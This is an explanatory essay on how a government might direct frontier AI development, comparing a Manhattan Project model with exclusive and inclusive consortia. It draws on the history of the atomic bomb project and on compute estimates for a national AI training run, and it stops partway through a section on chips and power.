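# The Manhattan Project, exclusive consortia and inclusive consortia as models for state-directed AI development

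## What are the three models, and what makes AI development state-directed?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems and largely decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Proposals for how a government could direct this work fall roughly into three models. In the Manhattan Project model, named after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, one government runs one secret project, largely through contractors. In an exclusive consortium, a few selected companies or states pool their resources, build the system together and withhold the main results from everyone else. An inclusive consortium is also a joint project, but any company or state that meets published conditions may join, and the benefits spread widely, sometimes to non-members.

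In mid-2025, Bostrom knew of no national government or international organisation that was publicly running a project at the forefront of AI (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). However, a commission that reports to the US Congress had called in 2024 for a Manhattan-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). AGI means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, though definitions differ slightly. Rendall and colleagues require only that it match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, while Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) requires that it can do essentially all economically relevant tasks.

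### What a government would be taking charge of

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier models as those trained with the most computing power so far, and says they may threaten national security. Computing power stands in for ability because a regulator can check it before training starts, whereas people often learn what a model can do only once it exists.

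A developer makes such a model by training it, not by writing its behaviour line by line. The developer starts with a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and shows it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. An algorithm adjusts the connections between the units when the network gets something wrong. This stage is called pre-training, and it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In post-training, the developer refines the raw model with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and from extra computation while the model is in use. This matters to any government that wants the power to stop development, because development now continues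 after pre-training.

Compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and use AI systems, makes frontier development very expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield expects the cost to rise much higher. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-2, released in 2019, and he thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. The data centre for it would draw as much power as a city of a million people, and the cumulative investment would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He argues that at that cost, only the biggest technology companies, national governments and groups of allies that pool their funds could still take part.

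Model weights are the strengths of the connections in a neural network, learned in training and stored as numbers in a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, or publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". So a government that acquires a model essentially gets a copy of a file, and the company can keep a copy too.

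### When is the state in charge?

Governments already fund, regulate and buy AI without directing its development. A project is state-directed if the government decides whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and also acquires the final model, so that it decides how, or whether, to deploy it. This test comes from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They needed a precise definition because they wanted forecasters to estimate the probability of a project led by the US government. They required both conditions because AI can do harm during development as well as after release. Their wording concerns the United States, but the test works for any government.

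The test is looser than it first appears. Formal authority over starting and stopping development is enough control, even if a company does all the work and officials don't choose the training data or technical settings. The government must also have a copy of the model that it can deploy as it sees fit, though it need not be the only copy. A right to regulate how the company deploys its own copy is not enough.

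Requiring companies to report to a regulator does not make AI development state-directed. The United States had roughly this arrangement between 2023 and January 2025, under Executive Order 14110. As Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes it in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to notify the government, outline how it would limit the hazards, and disclose what its safety testers found. Officials learned a good deal from these reports, but they gained neither control over the training run nor a copy of the model, so the arrangement meets neither condition for state direction. IAPS also considers a much stronger version, in which the White House gets a daily report on a training run and can force the company to stop if the president worries about safety or security. In this scenario, the president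 never intervenes, and the company trains and deploys its model as planned. This still isn't state direction, because the government doesn't get the model. By the same reasoning, the pre-approvals Belfield imagines for frontier training runs, similar to those for rocket launches, would only be regulation.

If a law required any company that trains a militarily important model to give the government a copy, the state could use the model as it liked, but the company alone would have decided to build it and when. IAPS therefore doesn't count this as state-directed development either. Ordinary government purchases of finished models also don't count, for the same reason.

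IAPS allows that the power to halt and the mandatory copy could together count as state direction. A government could therefore come to direct AI development one law at a time, without ever founding or naming a project.

An AI project can count as government-led when a private contractor builds to government order, even if the company's ownership doesn't change. The company runs the training on its own premises with its own staff, while the government has the authority to start and stop the work and gets a copy of the model to use freely at the end. American defence firms such as Lockheed Martin are the obvious comparison. Bostrom points out that the government typically owns no share of these firms but still exerts a great deal of control over them, as their main customer and through security clearances, export rules and officials who work inside their plants. A project can also be government-led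 if the company is forced to take part. The president might, for instance, impose a contract under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. IAPS classifies this as "legal compulsion" rather than "private contractor".

Owning shares in an AI company, on the other hand, does not by itself make the company's AI development state-directed. Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, reported in June that President Trump was exploring government stakes in American AI companies. A stake brings dividends and perhaps votes, but the company remains a private developer unless the government also gets authority over training and a usable copy of the model.

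A weakness of the test is that it is all-or-nothing, while real influence comes in degrees. IAPS had a reason to keep it that way, since a sliding scale would have made numerical forecasts difficult. But the test counts only a formal power to stop development, and officials who hold that power and never use it might shape a model less than officials who phone the chief executive every week.

### Who gets in, and who gets the results?

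A state-directed project can have any number of participants. IAPS distinguishes five forms: a government lab, a company that the state nationalises (takes into public ownership) partway through, a single willing contractor, a single company under compulsion, and a consortium, meaning any project with two or more labs. The number of labs does not fully separate the Manhattan Project model from a consortium, because a secret federal project that divided its work among three contractors would count as a consortium even if one general gave all the orders.

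The important distinction is between contractors, who are paid, and members, who contribute resources in return for a claim on the results, under rules the members have agreed on.

The three models are defined by who may join the project and who receives what it makes. In the Manhattan Project model, one government is the only member and the only recipient. An exclusive consortium selects a few members, who share the result among themselves. An inclusive consortium admits whoever meets its published conditions and shares the benefits more widely. Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the global satellite communications system from the 1960s, came close to the inclusive model. According to Forethought, Intelsat's permanent agreements had to be open to every state in the International Telecommunication Union. Members got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access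 to the inventions and technical data.

Admission to a project and access to its results are separate questions, and either can be open while the other is closed.

Bostrom's own proposal is an example of wide admission. He would leave AGI to one or more companies and let people, funds and governments all over the world buy shares, including rivals of the United States. With the ordinary regulation he takes as the baseline, this would not be state-directed. Yet he grants that the host government might restrict sales of AI services abroad, so an investor in Jakarta could receive dividends from a model she cannot use. He grants that it might even restrict sales of the most capable systems to its own citizens.

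Members do not necessarily get equal treatment either. Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a better precedent for an allied AI project than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because frontier AI has military uses that particle physics lacks. The United States leads the F-35 programme, and its partner states fall into three tiers. The tiers differ in how much a state pays, how much of the technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for subcontracts, and its place in the queue for aircraft.

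Conversely, a project can share its results widely without admitting outside members. A single company does this when it publishes its model's weights, which anyone with the chips to run the model can then use. States have done similar things. Belfield mentions the internet and GPS, which began in American defence and later came into general civilian use. A Manhattan Project for AI could in principle release its results afterwards in the same way.

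Part of the trouble is that "results" can mean several things. An AI project produces model weights, access to the model through an interface, technical know-how, and money, and its members can share any one of these without the others. A consortium with open membership could offer the whole world cheap access to its model, keep the weights strictly secret, and still count as inclusive.

When the members of a consortium are states, the two-part test needs a small extension, because the members may hold the power to start and stop development jointly, under their voting rule. In Intelsat's early years, the United States had about 60% of the votes, but Forethought notes that some important decisions also required a further 12.5% from other members. In an AI project with similar voting rules, a small partner might receive a copy of the model but have almost no say in its development. The group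 as a whole would be directing development, but that partner would be in much the same position as a government that receives its copy by law after the model is built.

Authors use no standard terms for these models. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a "centralized AGI project" under direct government control. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project", which they define by its aim of unilateral American control over AI development worldwide. They leave open how the project would bring in other developers at home and abroad. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, notes that "CERN for AI" and "Manhattan Project for AI" can each refer to various things, and doubts whether he wants to keep using the CERN label.

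"Inclusive" can refer to companies, to states or to both. A project that took in every leading American lab but no foreign partner would be inclusive towards companies but exclusive towards states. Belfield's plan brings together the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, but he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Like most real proposals, his plan falls somewhere between fully exclusive and fully inclusive. In their pure forms, the three models differ as follows.

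| Model | Members | Chain of command | Default secrecy | Ownership of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government; companies work as contractors | Single, with the government at the top | Everything secret, perhaps even the project's existence | The government |
| Exclusive consortium | A few selected companies or states | Shared under agreed rules, often with one government in the lead | Main results closed to non-members | The members, in agreed shares |
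| Inclusive consortium | Any company or state that meets published conditions | A joint body that votes under published rules | Rules and membership public; weights possibly secret | The members jointly, with benefits for others too |

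## How did the Manhattan Project work?

For the first three years of the American effort to build an atomic bomb, committees ran it, university scientists did the work, and the budget was small. The effort began to resemble the Manhattan Project model only in September 1942, when it got a single commander. Wartime-scale spending came after that.

The physics explains much of how the project was later organised. In late 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when hit by neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. The split, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. An unchecked chain reaction could make a bomb, but only with the right material. One candidate was uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so a factory would have to separate it by its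 slightly different weight. The other was plutonium, an artificial element that the Berkeley chemist Glenn Seaborg identified in early 1941. A nuclear reactor (or "pile", as it was then called) could make it from the common form of uranium. Most of the project's later work went into getting enough of one or the other.

### Three years of committees

President Franklin Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to warn him that Germany might be working on a bomb. The first federal money, $6,000, came in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Department of Energy's own history. That June, a new National Defense Research Committee took over the work under Vannevar Bush, a science administrator with access to the president. Bush imposed secrecy about two years before the project grew large, blocking further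 publication on uranium research and keeping foreign-born scientists off the committee.

In 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences whether uranium would matter in the coming war, and its answers disappointed him. In one review the academy expected no bomb before 1945, and in a second it could promise no immediate applications. In July a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that a bomb would need only ten kilograms of uranium-235 and could be ready in about two years. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible on research, but not to start production without a further presidential decision. A Top Policy Group took charge of policy. Its five members were Bush, the Harvard president James Conant, the vice president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. In January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl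 Harbor, Roosevelt returned Bush's next report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe.

Bush turned to the Army Corps of Engineers to build the factories, since it could also keep the work secure. In mid-1942 he negotiated the transfer of engineering design, procurement and site selection to the Army, along with about $54 million, or 60% of the proposed budget for 1943. The Corps names its districts after places, and *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces the project's name to its first headquarters, on Broadway in Manhattan.

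The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious. He delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the Army and the researchers. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, over Marshall. Within two days, according to Gosling, Groves had the Tennessee site and a higher priority rating for materials.

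### The chain of command

From then on, the project had a nearly linear chain of command. Roosevelt approved the largest commitments, and the Top Policy Group still set broad policy. Below it, a Military Policy Committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's research office decided matters such as which production methods to keep. Groves commanded everything else. Starting in the summer of 1943, his chief aide, Colonel Kenneth Nichols, ran the district from Tennessee. British scientists worked at every site after their government reluctantly accepted American leadership.

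Groves knew little nuclear physics, and he mostly left technical choices to the scientists and set deadlines for them. In October 1942, when the physicists in Chicago could not agree on the design of a production reactor, he gave them a week to decide. He told them that even a wrong decision was better than none and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out, and they reached a compromise.

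This worked less well on machinery. In January 1943 Groves told the contractors for one of the uranium plants to have the first unit running by 1 July, although its design was still changing. When the unit started up in the autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut it down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

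Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was a partial exception to military rule. Groves had planned to make its scientists commissioned officers. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit physicists, and several objected that a military chain of command was a poor way to make scientific decisions. Groves and Conant promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never militarised it. Oppenheimer supervised the science, while soldiers ran and guarded the post.

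Groves let scientists inside Los Alamos exchange ideas freely, as Oppenheimer had asked. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes a weekly colloquium for all staff members, where specialists heard how their work fitted into the rest. Groves tolerated it mainly for morale. Many factory workers, by contrast, did not know what they had been making until they heard about it on the radio after the bombing of Hiroshima.

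### Companies, priority and money

The Army itself built and ran very little. DuPont, the chemical company, designed, built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic uranium plant and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The Kellex Corporation designed the gaseous diffusion plant there, and Union Carbide ran it.

DuPont's contract paid its actual costs plus one dollar. The company had been accused of profiteering in the First World War, so it waived a normal profit, offered all patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended. Because the government reimbursed its costs, DuPont also didn't have to risk its own capital, which a company could hardly have done on such a doubtful project. Before it took the job, DuPont had told Groves that plutonium could be in mass production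 by 1945 at best, and that even this was unlikely.

DuPont asked for full charge of the plutonium work at Oak Ridge and got it. The Chicago physicists complained that their laboratory was turning into a DuPont subsidiary. They also thought the company's engineers were too cautious, notably for building many more uranium tubes into the Hanford reactor than the design seemed to need. In September 1944 that reactor started up, ran well for about three hours, then lost power and shut down. Xenon-135, a by-product of fission, was absorbing neutrons faster than the reactor could produce them. The operators fixed the problem by loading more uranium into DuPont's extra tubes.

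The priority rating determined whose orders suppliers filled first in the war economy, and Groves needed it for nearly everything, from lumber to electronic tubes. Even with the rating, the country had too little copper for the giant magnets at Oak Ridge, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and used it to wind the coils. Shortages of tubes, generators and skilled workers also persisted. Gosling reports that by the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using one-seventh of all the electric power generated in the United States.

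An early estimate put the project's cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and Roosevelt approved $500 million in December 1942. By the end of 1946 it had cost $2.2 billion, about fifteen times the early estimate. The secretary of war told members of Congress little about the spending and discouraged questions and visits. In February 1944 congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank cheque without knowing what it was for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). With so little scrutiny from Congress, Groves never had to defend the rising cost at a public hearing during the war.

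### Several routes at once

In the spring of 1942, nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work. Bush's advisers were looking at four:

- **Electromagnetic separation.** A magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more, so two collectors can catch the two kinds separately.
- **Gaseous diffusion.** Uranium gas passes through a porous barrier again and again, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more often.
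- **The centrifuge.** A fast-spinning cylinder pushes the heavier gas outwards, as in a cream separator.
- **Plutonium.** A reactor turns common uranium into plutonium, which chemists can then extract because it is a different element.

Conant wanted to fund all four methods to avoid losing time. In a letter to Bush that Lenfle quotes, he wrote that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might easily put one of them six months or a year behind another. Dropping any of them at that point might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Money was available, and a few months might decide the outcome of the war. In May 1942 the committee recommended pushing all four towards production.

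In October 1942, Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material each bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten. If they had estimated 100 pounds, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. No one could size a factory from such an estimate, but he started on several at once anyway, designing and building the plants while the research that should have come first was still going on.

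In November 1942, the Military Policy Committee made its only real cut, cancelling the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration. It sent the other three methods straight to full-scale plants. To save time, it skipped the usual pilot stage, in which engineers build a small plant to find faults before they build the large one. As a result, workers at the electromagnetic plant had to find the faults in the full-scale plant. The gaseous diffusion plant was an even bigger gamble, because contractors put up a building half a mile long before anyone could make the barrier the plant needed, which had to resist corrosion and have millions of microscopic holes in every square inch.

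By 1944 both uranium plants were in trouble. Philip Abelson, a physicist outside the project, had been working for the Navy on another method, liquid thermal diffusion, in which uranium isotopes separate slightly between a hot wall and a cold one. The Uranium Committee had considered the method in 1940 and dropped it, and Bush and Conant had later judged it too slow. Roosevelt had also told them to keep the Navy out, so Groves had not followed Abelson's progress. Oppenheimer now pointed out to Groves that the method could enrich uranium a little before it went to the other plants.

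Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build and start up a thermal diffusion plant with 2,142 columns, next to a power station that could supply the steam. Abelson's own plant had 100 columns. In 1945 the engineers at Oak Ridge decided to run the uranium through thermal diffusion first, then gaseous diffusion, and finally the electromagnetic plant.

Lenfle thinks that management scholars had long been wrong to treat the Manhattan Project as the classic example of a race, in which a manager backs several methods and picks the winner once there is enough information. For the first two years Groves and his colleagues did run it roughly like that, and by mid-1944 no uranium method was on course to win. The uranium effort recovered when they combined the methods instead of treating them as rivals. They could do this only because every method produced uranium-235, at different levels of purity. Nobody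 could have combined the uranium plants with the plutonium reactors in the same way.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos also worked on different bomb designs in parallel. It favoured the gun design, in which a charge fires one piece of bomb material down a barrel into another. Neither piece can sustain a chain reaction alone, but together they can. The laboratory put most of its effort into a plutonium gun because plutonium was the harder case, and a gun that worked with plutonium would need only small changes to work with uranium.

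A small group worked on a backup called implosion. Explosives around a ball of plutonium would squeeze it from all sides until it was dense enough for a chain reaction. The pressure had to be almost perfectly even, which nobody had ever achieved. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer ran the early tests in relative obscurity and had trouble achieving it too. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested squeezing the plutonium much faster, and Oppenheimer became interested.

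The gun was vulnerable to stray neutrons. Some atoms split spontaneously, and if one did while the two pieces were still approaching each other, the chain reaction would start early. The pieces would melt before they met, and the bomb would fizzle. Until 1944 the laboratory had only tiny samples of plutonium, made in a particle accelerator at Berkeley. In April it received the first plutonium from a reactor, which split spontaneously five times as often. Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb a neutron and become plutonium-240, a form much more prone to spontaneous fission. Seaborg had warned that this could happen.

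The samples came from a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, which DuPont had built despite the general rule against pilot plants. Without it, the laboratory might not have discovered the problem until the first deliveries arrived from Hanford in February 1945, half a year later.

On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun. The gun would still work with uranium, but Oak Ridge was not producing enough uranium-235. Hanford would soon produce plutonium, but Los Alamos had no bomb that could use it. If implosion failed too, Hanford, which cost far more than any other site except Oak Ridge, would contribute nothing to the war.

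Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in about two weeks. He created one division to experiment with implosion and design the bomb around it, and another for the explosives. He moved people to both from work on the uranium gun, which had become an ordinary engineering problem and no longer needed them. Conant sent scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired every civilian machinist he could find, and the Army supplied technically trained enlisted men.

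Oppenheimer also allowed for the possibility that the new measurements were wrong. He arranged to close down the work on purifying plutonium for the gun in a way that let him restart it. If he did so within the next month, the delay would be no more than a month.

In August, Groves promised the army chief of staff a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and, if the experiments went well, implosion bombs in the second quarter of that year. The implosion bombs came somewhat late. Los Alamos fixed the design around the end of February 1945, but enough doubt remained that Oppenheimer insisted on a full test. Groves reluctantly agreed to use up the plutonium. The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 and released as much energy as about 18,600 tons of TNT.

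The uranium gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. The laboratory had trusted the design enough to skip a test. A plutonium implosion bomb hit Nagasaki three days later. With hindsight, either of these very different routes would have been enough to produce a weapon that month, but a year earlier nobody could have said which one to cancel.

### What the money bought

Los Alamos, the laboratory where many famous physicists worked, is the best-known part of the project, but it accounted for a small share of the budget. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down about $1.9 billion of spending through the end of 1945, and Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog calculates most of the percentages.

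| Item | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium-235) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 84% of the project's spending. The gaseous diffusion plant cost $512 million, nearly seven times as much as Los Alamos. The thermal diffusion plant, which did much to rescue the uranium effort, cost under $16 million. So pursuing several approaches at once was expensive mainly when it involved large plants. Exploring alternative ideas, such as by keeping a few people on implosion, cost almost nothing by comparison.

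Employment followed the same pattern. Wellerstein found in a once-secret personnel report that the contractors' workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, of whom at most a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos and related sites. The peak understates how many people were involved, because so many left. Turnover in construction at Hanford averaged 20% a month, and some of those who resigned cited working conditions while others cited illness. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people, or roughly one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

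The Congressional Research Service calculates that the project took about 0.4% of US gross domestic product and 1% of federal spending in its most expensive year. A note to its table gives that year as 1946, apparently by mistake, since the monthly accounts that a reader transcribed below Wellerstein's article add up to $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946. Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944, just after Los Alamos gave up on the plutonium gun design.

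This was a great deal of money for a weapon that might not work, but modest compared with the rest of the war spending. By the Brookings figures, the United States spent more than three times as much on tanks.

Nearly all of these cost figures come from one book, Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World, 1939-1946* (1962), so they are less independent than they look. The book is the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which inherited the project. Hewlett was the commission's chief historian and had access to classified files, but by his own account its officials could modify his text. *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, from The President and the Bomb, therefore advises treating the book as a first draft. The officials' power to change the text is a bigger worry for the book's judgments than for its cost figures.

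### What made it fast?

The Manhattan Project took just over two and a half years to get from Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 to the Trinity test. Historians largely agree on the events but differ over how much of this speed to credit to secrecy and central command, and how much to money, priority and trying several approaches at once.

Gosling gives secrecy a good share of the credit, calling it "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. As long as the White House backed him, the money came, and he could give all his energy to the bomb. Secrecy plausibly did help with funding, given how far costs overran. But it also slowed the work. The purchasing system that hid Los Alamos from its suppliers caused long delays there, and guards and background checks made it harder to staff the plants. The timing is also evidence against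 secrecy as a cause of the project's speed, since Bush had stopped publication in 1940 and the secret work moved slowly for the next two years.

The case for central command is stronger. Within two days, Groves got what Marshall had failed to get over a summer. But his appointment, the higher priority rating and the first $500 million all came within about three and a half months of each other, so the faster progress that followed cannot show which mattered most.

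Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) excerpts a paper in which Lenfle and a co-author emphasize the project's trial and error and parallel trials, and object to treating it as a model of orderly management. Modern project managers work in phases and approve each one before the next begins. Experienced managers in their seminars react with distaste when they hear how Groves worked. He had no reliable plan because his numbers were accurate only to "within a factor of ten".

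However, Lenfle's study of the parallel routes also argues that a powerful management with a view of the whole project was indispensable. Events in the summer of 1944 support this. By then the parallel routes had stalled, and getting them moving again required someone who knew the state of every route, could see that a method the project had rejected could feed another, and could move a whole laboratory onto a backup within weeks. Rival teams with separate budgets would have had little reason to do any of this. Lenfle also grants that the project had almost unlimited resources, without which there would have been far fewer routes to manage.

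The failures of other countries offer a rough check on the proposed causes of the project's success. In Gosling's account, Britain led on the theory but could not afford a full programme while fighting for survival. Japan's programme could not keep a high priority as materials grew scarce. Germany had the scientists and an early start, but its government never formed a coherent strategy. The British and Japanese cases suggest that resources were necessary, and the German case suggests that direction was too. None of the three failed for lack of secrecy. On this evidence, secrecy is the least supported of the proposed causes, and it probably helped mainly to maintain the project's funding.

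### The handover to civilians

President Truman revealed the project on 6 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima, and within a week the government published a general technical account of it. Groves stayed in command and tried to preserve what he had built, although nobody had decided who should own it. He closed the thermal diffusion plant in September. More than 10,000 people left at the end of the war, and according to Wellerstein, the organisation decayed for another year while Congress delayed.

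With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress put both military and civilian nuclear work under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

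## Which features of the Manhattan Project would transfer to frontier AI?

The best-known proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI is only a few lines long. It is the first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. The commissioners asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Their definition of AGI is stricter than most because it requires a system to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

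The commissioners suggested that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and few companies would build a data centre for a customer whose budget might end the following year. The commissioners also suggested that the secretary of defence give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the higher of the government's two priority ratings for orders. Suppliers have to fill DX orders first, much as they did for Groves.

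The commissioners recommended none of the Manhattan Project's other features. They named no commander or site and did not say who would decide when training starts and stops. A government could carry out the whole recommendation and end up with only a very large purchasing programme.

In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described something closer to the original Manhattan Project. He forecast that the US government would be running an AGI project in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected them to work for a joint venture of laboratories, cloud companies and government, not for the army, and compared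 the venture's relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also wanted the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, because Congress had known so little about the bomb.

Aschenbrenner offered this mainly as a prediction, and it has a year or two left to come true. Officials have shown enthusiasm for the comparison. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). But the laboratories remain separate companies, and in mid-2026 The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalisation.

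### A known principle and a finish line

By 1942 physicists knew why an atomic bomb would work. They could estimate how much material it needed only to within a factor of ten, but they were confident that some amount would be enough and that success would be obvious. AI developers have a weaker basis for prediction in scaling laws, the observed regularities that models trained with more compute predict text better and usually become more capable. They have no theory for calculating how much compute would produce AGI, or for determining whether compute alone ever would.

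The lack of a finish line is the bigger problem. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, writes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that AGI is so hard to define that some people in the industry avoid the word. He would first aim for an AI researcher that compresses ten years of AI progress into one, a milestone called "AIR-10" that IAPS used in its forecasting workshop. This is a better target, but success would still be much harder to verify than it was at the Trinity test. Officials would have to compare a year's progress with the progress that would have happened anyway, and the contractor would have a strong incentive to overstate the difference.

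Groves could work backwards from the material a bomb needed to the size of the factories, and he had an obvious point at which to declare success. A crash programme for AGI has no such point, so emergency powers and priority ratings could continue for as long as officials thought the next model might be AGI.

AI also differs from the bomb in being useful before it is finished. An unfinished bomb is worthless, so only a government would pay for years of work on one. Companies sell every model they make on the way to AGI, and the revenue helps pay for the next. The scientific principle therefore carries over only weakly, and the finish line carries over only if the government picks a much narrower goal, such as a model that finds a certain class of software flaw.

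### One enormous training run, or several routes?

The Manhattan Project pursued several methods at once because nobody knew which would work. By contrast, a common argument for a national AI project is that it would pool everyone's chips for one training run.

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how large a training run such a project could carry out. Its first calculation assumes that the government spends $244 billion a year for three years. That is about 0.8% of US gross domestic product (GDP), the share that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme. Four-fifths of the money buys hardware. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, a dollar buys 22 billion operations per second in the first year, and 30% more in each later year. The project then runs all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed,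 using a less precise number format that doubles the speed. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP was half as large, and spending at that level would give 6 × 10²⁸ operations.

Their second calculation pools the AI hardware that American companies would probably own by then anyway, equivalent to about 27 million H100s, and gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which would be about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, which had the largest known training run when they wrote.

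According to Epoch AI, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to pass 10²⁶ operations, and on the trend there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. That projection doesn't include the size of the largest run, but it can be roughly estimated from the growth rate of about four times a year that Epoch AI has used for its forecasts. Starting from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶, the largest run would now be around 5 × 10²⁷, a fortieth of the size of the national project's. By the end of 2027 it would be around 2 × 10²⁸, or a tenth of the size. At that rate, a tenfold gap takes a little under two years to close, which fits Berg and Ho's conclusion that a national project could bring scaling forward by about two years. Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, had put a run of 2 × 10²⁹ within reach by 2030 without any national project.

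The 2027 date is probably already too early, because the calculation assumed three years of spending from 2025 and the US government did not start then. Berg and Ho also acknowledge that money cannot remove every delay. Developers usually do smaller training runs before attempting a new scale, and these take time regardless of funding. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it would also threaten the supply of chips.

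Their estimate is still useful for showing where the gain comes from. Even with no new money, pooling the existing chips would give the largest project four to five times the compute it would otherwise have, worth about a year of progress. But if the project followed Groves and ran four large training runs in parallel, each would get a quarter of the chips, roughly what the leading company had before the merger. A national project can have one enormous run or several routes at full scale, but it would need several times the budget to have both.

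The conflict mostly disappears at a small scale. Exploring alternatives cost the bomb project little until it built factories, and it costs AI researchers little until they start a frontier training run. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that private money goes heavily to generative AI built on one design, the transformer, and that public money should go to other approaches in case one proves better. A merged project could also combine methods that rival companies now hide from each other, as Oak Ridge eventually did when it used its uranium plants in combination. Pursuing several routes at once would therefore transfer to research, but much less easily to the largest training runs.

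### Chips and power in place of uranium

The Manhattan Project had almost no competition for enriched uranium in 1943. The scarce inputs to frontier AI are chips and electricity, which every large technology company is trying to buy, so a government project would have to wait for supplies or be given priority over other buyers.

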